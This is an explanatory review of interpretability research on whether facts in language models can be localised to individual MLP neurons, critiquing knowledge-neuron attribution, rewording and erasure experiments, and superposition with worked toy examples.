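All three methods are versions of integrated gradients and could share the same faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues divided the facts into stable and unstable groups by score, so the difference they report between the groups' scores, with very high statistical significance, was guaranteed.

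The analysis appears to cover the whole dataset, so it may also include many facts the models don't know. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often switched between right and wrong answers when a question was reworded, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 per cent. If the answer changes, there is little reason to expect the same neurons to produce it. Chen and colleagues suspect that stable facts are the ones a model has learned well. Their unstable example fits this, since the unedited model described Ahlhaus as the mayor of Bremerhaven, when he had been mayor of Hamburg. A fairer test would use only facts that a model gets right in every wording.

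A fact can get a low score even if a small, fixed set of neurons appears in every list. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and each list contains the same four neurons plus five that respond only to that wording. The score is the 4 shared neurons divided by all 49 neurons, or 0.08. The fact therefore counts as unstable, although Dai and colleagues' filter would return the same four neurons.

### Erasing the neurons for one wording

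Chen and colleagues also zeroed the weights of the neurons found with one wording, then asked the question in that wording and in others. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model got wrong afterwards, first for the original wording and then for the others.

| Facts | Neurons erased | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Found with one wording | 55 / 47 | 33 / 34 | 28 / 30 |
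| Unstable | Found with one wording | 50 / 9 | 36 / 11 | 34 / 4 |
| Unstable | Found with any wording | 65 / 60 | 44 / 45 | 36 / 40 |
| Unstable | Consistently high-scoring | 55 / 40 | 35 / 35 | 34 / 30 |

For stable facts, erasing the neurons for one wording affects the other wordings about as much as the original, but for unstable facts it mostly affects only the original. The result for unstable facts counts against the explanation with four shared neurons, because erasing the neurons on any one list would erase those four too.

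Erasing the neurons for every wording at once affects all the wordings, but it also damages the model. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 105 to 202 per cent, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when only one wording's neurons were erased. In LLaMA3, the score for preserving unrelated answers fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Part of this damage may come from the number of neurons erased, which is large because the lists for different wordings barely overlap. Erasing the same number of random neurons would show how much of the damage comes from the number alone.

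The last row is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that unstable facts have no fixed set of neurons. They chose the neurons in this row by computing each neuron's average score over the wordings, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, and keeping those with a high value of 0.7μ − 0.3σ. Erasing these neurons affected the other wordings nearly as often as the original in both Llama models, and raised perplexity by only 6 to 10 per cent. So even unstable facts have neurons that matter however the question is worded. Most of these neurons probably have moderate scores for every wording and miss the cut-off for any one wording's list. The consistent set may also be larger, which would add to its effect.

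Erasing any of these sets usually doesn't stop the Llama models from giving the right answer. LLaMA3 still gives it about two-thirds of the time, even with the wording that the researchers used to find the neurons.

### Neurons that belong to a question

Chen and colleagues propose query localisation to replace the idea that each fact has a location. On this view, neurons are tied to the wording of a question, and attention selects the right ones when the model is asked that question. In the special case of a stable fact, differently worded questions use the same neurons.

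Their evidence for the first half comes from suppressing or amplifying different sets of neurons while asking one question. The neurons found with that question's own wording had the largest effect. For unstable facts, the neurons found with other wordings had much less effect, especially when the researchers used only neurons common to all the other wordings. Some difference was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected the question's own neurons for their effect on that question. The set common to all the other wordings must also often be empty or nearly empty for unstable facts.

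The researchers also chose words in the prompt that received a lot of attention, then raised or lowered the attention to them. Lowering the attention made the answer less probable and reduced the activation of the neurons found with that wording of the question. It had little effect on neurons found with other wordings or on random neurons. Raising the attention had a smaller effect on the answer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that attention was already selecting the right neurons.

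But this intervention was very broad. The attention paid from each position adds up to 1, so in each attention head a word receives a total of 1 on average. The researchers selected every word that received more than 0.3. The other words received at most 0.3 each, so the intervention covered at least 70 per cent of the attention. Weakening that much attention would keep much of the prompt from reaching the blank. In the toy network, neuron A would also become less active if attention didn't bring "Ireland" to the blank, even though A is the only neuron for the fact and there are no others to select from.

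*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) extends the first half of the proposal from wordings to tasks, reporting that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes. (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reverses the design, keeping the person or place fixed and varying what the prompt asks about it.)

### Several sets for the same fact

The neurons could also change because the fact is stored redundantly, with different wordings relying on different sets of neurons. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports redundant sets. It calls them degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job but each have other jobs too. One set might also help with the capital of China, for example, and another with the capital of the United States.

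Despite its name, a "degenerate knowledge neuron" in this paper is a collection of sets, B₁ to Bₙ, that satisfies two conditions for a fact:

P(answer with all sets active) ≈ P(answer with only Bᵢ active), for every i

P(answer with no set active) ≪ P(answer with only Bᵢ active), for every i

To find the sets, the researchers start with the fact's knowledge neurons and group those with strong connections. They define the distance between neurons in adjacent layers as 1/|w|, where w is the weight of the connection. For neurons in layers that aren't adjacent, they add up the distances along the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. They treat neurons in the same layer as infinitely far apart. They then raise a distance threshold and join neurons closer than the threshold into clusters. Each cluster lasts over some range of thresholds before it merges with something else, and the researchers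 keep those whose range is at least half as wide as the longest-lasting cluster's. Finally, they discard clusters that give the answer a probability below 0.3 when activated.

The researchers acknowledge that this distance ignores whether a connection is positive or negative, which could be a serious problem for finding backups. In the toy network with the backup neuron D, neuron A's output keeps D inactive. Their connection is the dot product of A's writing vector and D's detecting vector, which is −1, so their distance is 1. The method would therefore tend to put A and its backup in the same set, when they should be in different ones.

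The researchers tested the sets by suppressing some or all of them in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. An earlier version of *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives these results for GPT-2, as percentage falls in the probability of the answer.

| Number of sets for the fact | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some sets suppressed (average) | 7.9 | 8.6 | 12 | 11 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
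| All sets suppressed | 53 | 44 | 92 | 53 | 32 | 61 |

A distributed fact can also produce averages like these, which look like redundancy. Suppose four neurons each add 3 to the score for "Dublin", and eleven other words have a score of 0. With all four active, the probability of Dublin is almost 100 per cent. Removing one neuron lowers it by 0.1 per cent, removing two by 3 per cent and removing three by 35 per cent, an average of 13 per cent. Removing all four lowers it by 92 per cent. These figures are almost the same as those in the table for four sets, although each neuron contributes only a quarter of the score.

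Better evidence comes from suppressing one set of neurons, then two, and so on. In the published version, the answer's probability fell by less than 20 per cent while any set was left, and by about 40 to 60 per cent when none was. Other ways of grouping the neurons gave a less abrupt change. But the researchers had kept only sets that could produce the answer on their own, so they had partly selected for this result. On average, GPT-2 also still gave the answer about 44 per cent of its original probability after they suppressed every set, so something outside the sets must contribute too.

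None of this shows that different wordings of a fact use different sets of neurons. The closest evidence, from a training experiment, suggests that they don't. The researchers taught GPT-2 new, false answers by changing only the degenerate neurons. The model then gave the new answer to 57.8 per cent of the questions, and to 51.1 per cent when they were reworded. If each set served only one wording, we might expect a larger gap. However, the researchers trained the model on many facts at once, so the result is only weak evidence about the neurons for any single fact.

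### Neurons common to a dataset

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude from their own rewording test that existing methods can't localise individual facts. They argue that capabilities, such as doing mathematics, can be localised.

For what they call the fidelity test, they took 1,000 facts from CounterFact and had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reword each one four times. They then applied three localisation methods to GPT-J and compared the results for each pair of wordings. Dai and colleagues' method found 15.3 neurons per prompt on average, with an overlap of 37.3 per cent. The top three layers from causal tracing overlapped by 32.7 per cent, and the results of a method that looks for whole chains of components overlapped by 7.2 per cent. (The paper's introduction assigns the percentages differently, but its summary table agrees with these.)

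An overlap of 37.3 per cent is far more than chance would produce, although Huang and colleagues consider it too low for a stored fact. It amounts to about six shared neurons out of 15, whereas two random lists of 15 from the model's 458,752 MLP neurons would share about 0.0005 on average. The result for causal tracing is less impressive, since two random choices of three layers out of 28 would overlap by 11 per cent.

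For the reliability test, they re-examined the kind of evidence originally offered for each method. With Dai and colleagues' method, doubling the activations of the selected neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1 per cent of samples, compared with 72.3 per cent for equally many random neurons. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered that probability for 72.4 per cent of samples, compared with 82.6 per cent for random neurons. These last two figures count how often the probability fell, so a tiny fall from zeroing random neurons counts as much as a large one. Even so, zeroing neurons that supposedly support the answer should lower its probability more reliably than this.

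Similarly, *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that zeroing the neurons selected by integrated gradients raised the probability of the right answer in 17 of 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points. The method may therefore work less well in other models than in BERT, where Dai and colleagues saw the probability fall by 29 per cent on average.

To localise capabilities, Huang and colleagues averaged each neuron's attribution score over a dataset and kept the neurons whose averages stood out most. They did this separately for two halves of the dataset. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the two sets of neurons in Llama2-7B overlapped by 96.42 per cent. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap ranged from 83.62 to 98.32 per cent.

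Comparing this with 37.3 per cent for facts is unfair. Each half of the 1,600 GSM8K problems gives an average over 800 prompts, which removes most of the noise, while each list for a fact comes from one prompt. If neurons' scores on two single prompts have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between two averages over n prompts is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

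With n = 800 and r = 0.04, this is 0.97. So two halves of a dataset can agree almost perfectly even if the neurons for any two problems have very little in common. A fair comparison would either use single mathematics problems or average over hundreds of wordings of one fact.

The selected neurons also probably don't represent a capability for mathematics. Llama2-7B solved none of the GSM8K problems even before the researchers erased anything, so these neurons can't have been producing correct solutions. Erasing them lowered accuracy by 16 points on an emotion recognition test and by 37 points on a test of judging film reviews. Erasing the neurons found with the emotion test lowered accuracy on the same two tests by almost as much, 14 and 36 points. Erasing random neurons made little difference, so the selected neurons do matter, but they seem to serve many tasks, much as neuron B in the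 toy network serves every capital.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose one wording of a fact gives a set of neurons S and another gives a set T. An experimenter could erase S, then both sets, and test both wordings after each erasure. The main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | S erased, S's wording | S erased, T's wording | Both sets erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is distributed over many neurons | Small loss | Similar small loss | Somewhat larger loss |
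| The fact is redundant, and either set is enough | Little loss | Little loss | Large loss |
| Each wording depends on its own neurons | Clear loss | Little loss | About the same loss as from each wording's own set |
| The wordings use the same neurons, but the scores are noisy | Some loss | Similar loss | Larger loss |

Chen and colleagues' results for unstable facts in LLaMA3 fit the third row best. Erasing the neurons for one wording caused errors on 34 per cent of prompts with that wording and 4 per cent of prompts with the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the first figure only to 36 per cent, though it should have jumped if the sets were redundant. The rise was larger in GPT-2, from 50 to 65 per cent, so the sets may be partly redundant there. The consistently high-scoring neurons suggest that a shared, more distributed set of neurons also contributes, which the separate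 lists mostly miss.

Noise could still account for part of the low overlap. To measure it, an experimenter could keep the question the same, put different irrelevant sentences in front of it, and compare the resulting lists of neurons. If these lists also differ a lot, we shouldn't expect the lists for reworded questions to overlap more.

Testing a different fact in the same wording, a control the 2021 experiment lacked, would also help. If "The capital of Ireland is" and "The capital of France is" share more neurons than two wordings of the fact about Ireland do, the method is mainly finding neurons for the wording or the relation. *Darkness Visible* gives some reason to expect this, because on average 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a fact belonged to a group of 27 that recurred across very different facts. The paper cautions that some overlap was likely anyway, since both groups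 consist of influential neurons.

The most direct check would use a model trained to store a fact only in known neurons, as in the LACUNA testbed. The method should then find those neurons for every wording of the fact, and any differences between its lists would be errors.

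## Whether attribution finds storage or only influence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran a check of this kind with whole sentences instead of facts. They wrote each sentence into neurons they had chosen, then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons. Integrated gradients, the method of Dai and colleagues, did far better than chance but missed most of the neurons in three of the four models. Other studies of models that write from left to right suggest that it also picks up other kinds of neurons, such as those that promote a whole class of words and those that are active for almost any question.

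### Looking for neurons whose contents are known

The sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predated 2021, so they couldn't have learned the sentences already. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1 per cent of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the writing vectors of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. They then used each localisation method to select the same number of neurons.

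The researchers also used passages that models had memorised in their original training, such as Bible verses, postal addresses and computer code. Because nobody knows which neurons are responsible for these passages, they zeroed the 0.5 per cent of neurons that each method ranked highest for a passage (about 1,500 in GPT-2 XL). They then measured how much of that passage and the other memorised passages the model still got right. The last two columns give the results for GPT-2 XL.

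| Method | Written neurons found, range over the models | Accuracy lost on the passage, in points | Accuracy lost on other passages, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (pruning) | 46% to 56% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming (pruning) | 35% to 59% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 14% to 54% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14% to 54% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

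The two pruning methods learn to switch off many neurons at once while the model continues to recite the text. Chang and colleagues think these methods did best because they consider neurons together, while the others score each neuron individually. Choosing the most active neurons did worse than all four methods in the table, though still much better than chance.

Each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had trained, so when integrated gradients found 14 per cent of the trained neurons, 86 per cent of its selections were wrong. Integrated gradients measures a neuron's whole effect on the text, so a neuron that already helped with similar sentences could outrank one that the researchers had just trained. The test may also be slightly unfair, because some of the trained neurons may contribute little to reciting the text. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and trained a small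 share of neurons partly to make it less likely.

None of the methods Chang and colleagues tested found neurons that served only one passage. Erasing the neurons found for one address often damaged recall of other addresses, and erasing those for a poem could damage recall of Shakespeare or the Bible. The damage to other passages was worse in the largest model, Pythia-6.9B. Erasing the neurons Hard Concrete found there lowered the score on the chosen passage by 57.7 points and on the others by 14.7, compared with 32.3 and 4.9 for integrated gradients. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them.

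They also compared zeroing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with zeroing the same number in a single layer. Spreading them out erased more of the memorised passage than zeroing them in any single layer except one very early layer, where zeroing neurons damaged every passage. A memorised passage therefore seems to depend on many layers.

These results concern recitation. Chang and colleagues distinguish this from knowing a fact, which a model should be able to state in different words. A neuron that helps a model continue one fixed string may not help it with a paraphrase. *LACUNA* comes closer to studying facts by writing the names, phone numbers and email addresses of invented people into a model. It divides these people into six groups and trains a separate set of weights for each, so researchers can also check whether a search for one group's details identifies another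 group's weights.

### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

Integrated gradients requires many calculations for every prompt. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs only one normal run of the model. Write s for the stream vector at the last position just after a layer's attention step, m for a neuron's activation in that layer, and v for its writing vector. The neuron's score is

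Score = log p(answer | s + mv) − log p(answer | s)

Here p is the probability the answer would have if the model skipped all later layers and converted the vector directly to word probabilities. The score is therefore the rise in the answer's log probability from adding this neuron's output alone.

In the toy network, neuron A raises the probability of Dublin from 8 per cent to 40 per cent, which gives it a score of 1.57. Neuron B raises it from 8 per cent to 18 per cent and scores 0.75, about half as much as A.

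Yu and Ananiadou chose the logarithm because an answer's probability tends to stay low through most of the layers and rise steeply near the end. The same contribution therefore looks larger in a late layer. When they scored neurons by the rise in plain probability, the top neurons in Llama-7B all came from layers 23 to 31. With log probability they came from layers 17 to 31. (Dai and colleagues' score doesn't have this particular problem, since it measures every neuron's effect on the final output.)

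They used trivia questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept those for which the model ranked the right answer among its top ten words and above other words of the same kind, which left 1,350 questions for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores. The average probability of the right answer fell from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT-2 large and from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B.

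That is a large effect for ten of Llama-7B's 352,256 MLP neurons. Zeroing the ten most active neurons instead raised the probability slightly, to 8.6 per cent in GPT-2 large and 22.9 per cent in Llama-7B. These neurons may therefore be making other words more likely.

The researchers then zeroed the top 100 MLP neurons for each question together with the top 200 "attention neurons", the corresponding units inside attention heads. The probability of the right answer fell by more than 99 per cent in both models, compared with 0.14 per cent when they zeroed random neurons. They conclude that a few hundred neurons have a great deal of influence, even though many others contribute.

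Their sums for Llama-7B suggest that the contribution of those others is very large. Depending on the kind of answer, the positive scores of all the MLP neurons add up to between 69 and 91. Negative scores cancel most of this, leaving a total between 2.5 and 6.5. The top 100 neurons add up to between 5.5 and 7.0, so they can match or exceed the total while providing only 7 to 10 per cent of the positive contributions. When two large sums nearly cancel, removing a small part of one of them can decide the outcome. The 99 per cent fall is therefore compatible with a fact distributed over thousands of neurons. (Many of the small scores may also be incidental, from neurons that are active for some other reason and happen to favour the answer a little.)

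Yu and Ananiadou use the term "value neurons" for neurons that directly raise the answer's probability. They also looked for "query neurons", which activate the value neurons and may contain no information about the answer. An earlier neuron's query score is u·k, where u is the vector it adds to the stream and k is the value neuron's detecting vector. The score measures how much the earlier neuron contributes to the match. In the toy network, any component that writes the 1 for Ireland into the stream would be a query neuron for neuron A.

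The value neurons in the MLPs got their activation mainly from attention in the middle and deep layers, and the attention neurons got theirs mainly from MLP neurons in the shallow and middle layers. Zeroing the top 1,000 shallow query neurons for each question lowered the answer's probability by 95 per cent in both models, compared with about 1 per cent for 1,000 random neurons. These results fit the three-stage account of Geva and colleagues, in which early MLPs enrich the subject before attention extracts an answer.

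Value neurons recur across questions more than query neurons do. In Llama-7B, 18 value neurons were among the top 300 for more than half the questions about capitals, but only one query neuron was. One value neuron in GPT-2 large promotes countries including Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland, so it probably works much like neuron B.

Query neurons look like better candidates for storing something specific, but they may only respond to the subject, which also changes from question to question. A neuron that responds only to the name "Ireland" would recur as rarely as one that stores its capital. To tell them apart, an experimenter could zero the query neurons for Ireland's capital and then ask which languages people speak there. If the model could no longer answer that either, the neurons would be identifying Ireland, not storing one fact about it. Yu and Ananiadou did compare related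 and unrelated questions, but for attention heads. Zeroing the ten most important heads for one kind of answer in Llama-7B lowered the probability of answers of that kind by 48.2 per cent and of unrelated kinds by 8.7 per cent. The heads were selective for a kind of answer, which is much broader than a single fact.

### Discounting neurons that recur

The 2021 experiment allowed the same neuron to count as a knowledge neuron for hundreds of different facts. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) added a penalty for such overlap and tested it on Llama-2-7B.

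They turned each question into a multiple-choice question, so the model could answer with one letter even when the full answer was long. They computed each neuron's attribution score over three prompt templates, shuffling the order of the options so that no letter was always right. For each question, they listed the neurons that passed Dai and colleagues' cut-off. They then multiplied each neuron's score by

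log(number of lists / (number of lists containing the neuron + 1))

Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words that appear in most documents. Finally, they listed the top 20 neurons for each question and removed "common neurons", those found on more than 30 per cent of the lists. This left about 13 neurons per question for a set of school exam questions in six subjects, and 15 for a set of factual questions in six languages.

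To test selectivity, they doubled or zeroed the selected neurons and compared the change in the right answer's probability with the change for questions from other subjects or languages. A ratio of 1 between the two changes means the neurons mattered just as much for the unrelated questions.

| Neurons | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
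| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| With the penalty, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| With the penalty, common neurons removed | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

On the subject questions, the neurons found by Dai and colleagues' method were no more important for their own question than for questions in a different field. This is strong evidence that a high attribution score alone doesn't show that a neuron is specific to a fact, at least with multiple-choice questions in this model. The penalty helps a lot, but the ratios are noisy, since even random neurons had a ratio of 2.0. Unrelated questions are also an easy comparison, as they were in the 2021 experiment.

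The high ratios for languages probably have little to do with facts. The questions were about things like birthplaces and employers, and the unrelated questions were in other languages, so a neuron that promotes Japanese text would easily get a high ratio. Different languages shared only 2 to 13 per cent of their neurons, while different subjects shared 35 to 49 per cent.

Zeroing these neurons also changed the model's choice for only 18.2 per cent of the subject questions and 24.8 per cent of the language questions.

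Chen, Dejl and Toni also report "localized regions" for the school subjects, analogous to functional regions in the brain. They plotted each neuron by its layer and its number within the layer, and saw concentrations in the middle layers (given as 15 to 18 in one place and 10 to 15 in another) and around layer 30, near the top. But the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so renumbering them doesn't change the model's behaviour. The evidence therefore supports concentration in certain layers, but not regions within a layer.

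When the neurons for each subject were pooled, their activity predicted the right answers to new questions with 96 per cent accuracy for biology and 67 per cent for chemistry, close to the model's own 96 and 71 per cent. The answer can therefore be read from these neurons, but this doesn't show that they store it, because they could have received it from somewhere else.

The common neurons are mostly in the top layer. Their writing vectors, when converted to words, correspond to function words such as "in" and "and", punctuation, the names of months, and the option letters B and C. A neuron that promotes the letter B has a real effect on a multiple-choice answer, so integrated gradients correctly gives it a high score when B is the right option. But a high score on a biology question does not show that the neuron stores any biological facts.

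Attribution can be useful even if it finds only influence. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' score to two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model, using yes-or-no questions about whether a belief is racist, sexist or otherwise biased. They report that amplifying the neurons they found this way reduced social bias more consistently than seven other methods, while largely preserving the models' reasoning ability. This could work whether the neurons hold knowledge about bias or only make the models more cautious.

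### The same neurons for Paris and Jupiter

In *Darkness Visible*, a 2026 preprint, Peter Balogh argues that knowledge neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small don't store facts. He scored that layer's 3,072 neurons on 20 factual prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. When he zeroed the top 20 neurons, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points.

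Balogh proposes that these neurons do routing. On this view, attention has already brought the answer into the residual stream by the last layer, and the MLP only amplifies or suppresses it. He examined 27 neurons in detail, including the eight above. Five promote very common words like "the" and "in", ten suppress unlikely candidates, and others respond to features of the text such as paragraph boundaries. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favoured "moon" before the MLP. The five neurons that promote common words shifted the prediction towards "the", and the rest of the MLP brought it back to "moon". He saw the same pattern in 10 of 12 prompts.

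He also tested whether the other neurons in the layer could produce answers on their own. For 160 prompts, he added up their contributions, starting with the largest, and ranked the words by the result. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". For the capital of France, Paris ranked 6,092nd. In a smaller sufficiency test on five pairs of countries, copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to the other's never made the model give the first country's capital.

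The recurrence is good evidence against a separate set of neurons for each fact in this layer. "Routing" is a stronger claim, since it suggests that the neurons determine which path the computation takes. *Darkness Visible* identifies one neuron whose activation indicates which of two patterns the layer is in, but zeroing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this neuron reflects the pattern without determining it, and describes its account as diagnostic, not causal. The recurring neurons can be described more simply as promoting and suppressing broad classes of words.

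The last layer is also an unlikely place to find facts. Causal tracing had pointed to earlier MLPs, and *Darkness Visible* accepts that middle layers may promote the right answer. It also suggests that ROME edits change routing instead of stored facts, but an experiment on the last layer can't show this because ROME edits middle layers.

The evidence comes from a single author, who tested 20 prompts on one layer of a model with 124 million weights. The preprint leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, where Dai and colleagues found their neurons, and there is reason to expect a difference. A GPT model finishing "The capital of France is" may well continue with "the" or "a", so a neuron that promotes such words can lower the probability of "Paris". BERT's input includes the full stop after the blank, which makes these words unlikely, so neurons that promote them should matter less.

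### How zeroing neurons with positive scores can help the answer

In Dai and colleagues' formula, a positive score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability of the answer, so it seems strange that zeroing twenty high-scoring neurons would raise it.

The ranking may explain this result. *Darkness Visible* doesn't specify whether it ranked neurons by score or by absolute score. If it used absolute scores, the top 20 could include many neurons with negative scores, which lower the probability of the answer, so zeroing them should raise it. The result would then be expected and wouldn't count against Dai and colleagues, who kept only neurons with high positive scores.

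The same thing can happen even if every score is positive. Suppose the only possible words are "Paris", "the" and "a", with scores of 1, 0 and 0 before the last MLP. Neuron P adds 3 to "the" and subtracts 2 from "a". Neuron Q does the opposite.

| Active neurons | Score of "Paris" | Score of "the" | Score of "a" | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| P only | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
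| Q only | 1 | −2 | 3 | 12% |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% |

In one example, two neurons each suppress the word that the other promotes. Zeroing either one lowers the probability of "Paris" from 33 per cent to 12, so each gets a score of 0.21. Zeroing both raises the probability to 58 per cent. Neither neuron stores anything about France, but a search that ablates one neuron at a time would select both.

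Scaling the whole layer together, as Dai and colleagues almost certainly did, avoids this error and gives each neuron a score of −0.12. But it can produce a similar error when, for example, a neuron raises the logit of "Paris" a little and that of "the" somewhat more. While the layer's activations are scaled far down and "the" is unlikely, the neuron raises the probability of "Paris". Once the other neurons are active enough to make "the" likely, it lowers that probability. Integrated gradients averages over the whole range, so the neuron's score can be positive even though it lowers the probability of "Paris" in a normal run.

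GPT-2 also rescales its final vector to a standard size before scoring the words. Removing neurons with large outputs can therefore magnify everything that remains, including an answer supplied by attention. Several of the recurring neurons are active on 80 to 90 per cent of all words, so setting them to zero puts the model in a state it is rarely in. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would be a less disruptive test.

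Yu and Ananiadou's results make it unlikely that MLP neurons in GPT models only interfere with the answer. Zeroing ten neurons selected by their score cut the answer's probability by more than half in both of their models. However, those neurons came from several layers, and the score selected only neurons that directly raised the answer's probability.

Researchers could find where the effect changes direction by repeating Balogh's experiment with signed scores, zeroing the neurons first one at a time and then in growing groups. Chang and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem: zeroing neurons one at a time was not the best way to choose which ones to remove together. Their pruning methods evaluate neurons in combination, so running them on the same 20 prompts could show whether any group of neurons in the last layer supports the right answers.

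## An attempt to read athletes' sports from individual neurons

The methods described so far rank neurons by their effect on an answer. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) instead tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They traced the lookup to five neighbouring MLPs, tested two ideas about how the neurons there work, and rejected the strict form of both. They gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. Other attempts on large models would probably meet part of the same difficulty, because a large model can store many more facts than it has neurons, and most of its neurons are likely involved in storing many facts.

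The Google DeepMind researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights and 32 layers, each with about 10,000 MLP neurons. They gave it one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From a larger list of athletes in Wikidata, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. This filter probably let in some lucky guesses. If the model confidently picked a random sport for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, about 333 of them would pass.

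Nanda and colleagues chose athletes' sports because a model mostly has to memorise them. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball barely helps it predict George Brett's sport. The model also needs the whole name to identify a person, because Adam Smith, for example, shares a first name with Adam Driver and a surname with Will Smith.

### Three athletes in two neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated things. Superposition is a proposed explanation for such neurons. On this account, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity, and the patterns share neurons. (A feature is any property of the text that the model represents, such as that it is about Michael Jordan.)

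Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three athletes. Jordan's pattern is (1, 0), Babe Ruth's is (0, 1), and the football player Andy Dalton's is (0.7, 0.7). A later layer can check for an athlete by taking the dot product of the two activations with that athlete's pattern.

| Athletes in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for Jordan | Reading for Ruth | Reading for Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
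| Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Dalton | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Jordan and Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

When the text is about one athlete, that athlete has the highest reading, but the others aren't all zero. These unwanted readings are called interference. When Jordan and Ruth are both present, the interference adds up and the layer detects Dalton, who isn't mentioned. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Nanda and colleagues expected superposition for facts about people because a model never has to represent Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth on the same token.

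Real layers also have many more dimensions, so patterns can overlap much less. In 10,000 dimensions, two random patterns of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.01, compared with 0.7 for Jordan and Dalton.

Both neurons are polysemantic, but they aren't equally important for every athlete. Zeroing neuron 1 removes Jordan, because he doesn't activate neuron 2. The same change leaves Dalton with the pattern (0, 0.7), which the later layer would decode as Ruth. So the only neuron that matters for one fact can also be needed for another.

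### Where the lookup happens

In the second of the study's five posts, the Google DeepMind team looked for the components that bring the sport to the end of the prompt. The most important was an attention head in layer 16 (counting from 0), which usually reads from the last token of the athlete's name. The vector at that token therefore had to encode the sport already. The researchers used the head's weights to build a probe, a classifier that computes a score for each sport as a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

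They then applied the probe to earlier layers and removed parts of the model that didn't seem to matter. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Version of the model | Right sport |
|---|---|
| Full model (the researchers kept only athletes it got right) | 100% |
| Probe in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Probe applied after layer 6 | About 90% |
| Probe after layer 6, given only the name and no attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
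| The same, with the MLPs up to layer 15 included | Up to 94% |

Attention in layers 0 and 1 is essential because it combines the parts of the name at the last token. After that, the MLPs do most of the lookup. The probe can read the sport even when the prompt contains only the name, so the model looks up the sport without being asked about it. This fits the early enrichment stage in Geva and colleagues' three-stage account.

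For athletes with two-token names, the researchers could simplify the input to the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, then turn that sum into scores for the three sports and pick the right sport 86 per cent of the time. To explain the lookup, the researchers had to explain what the roughly 50,000 neurons in these MLPs do.

### Testing two explanations

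The five MLPs have to respond to the combination of first name and surname, which takes more than adding up evidence from each. Suppose each name contributed a fixed amount to the basketball score. The scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would then have the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the two real players scored high, the two invented ones would have to score just as high on average.

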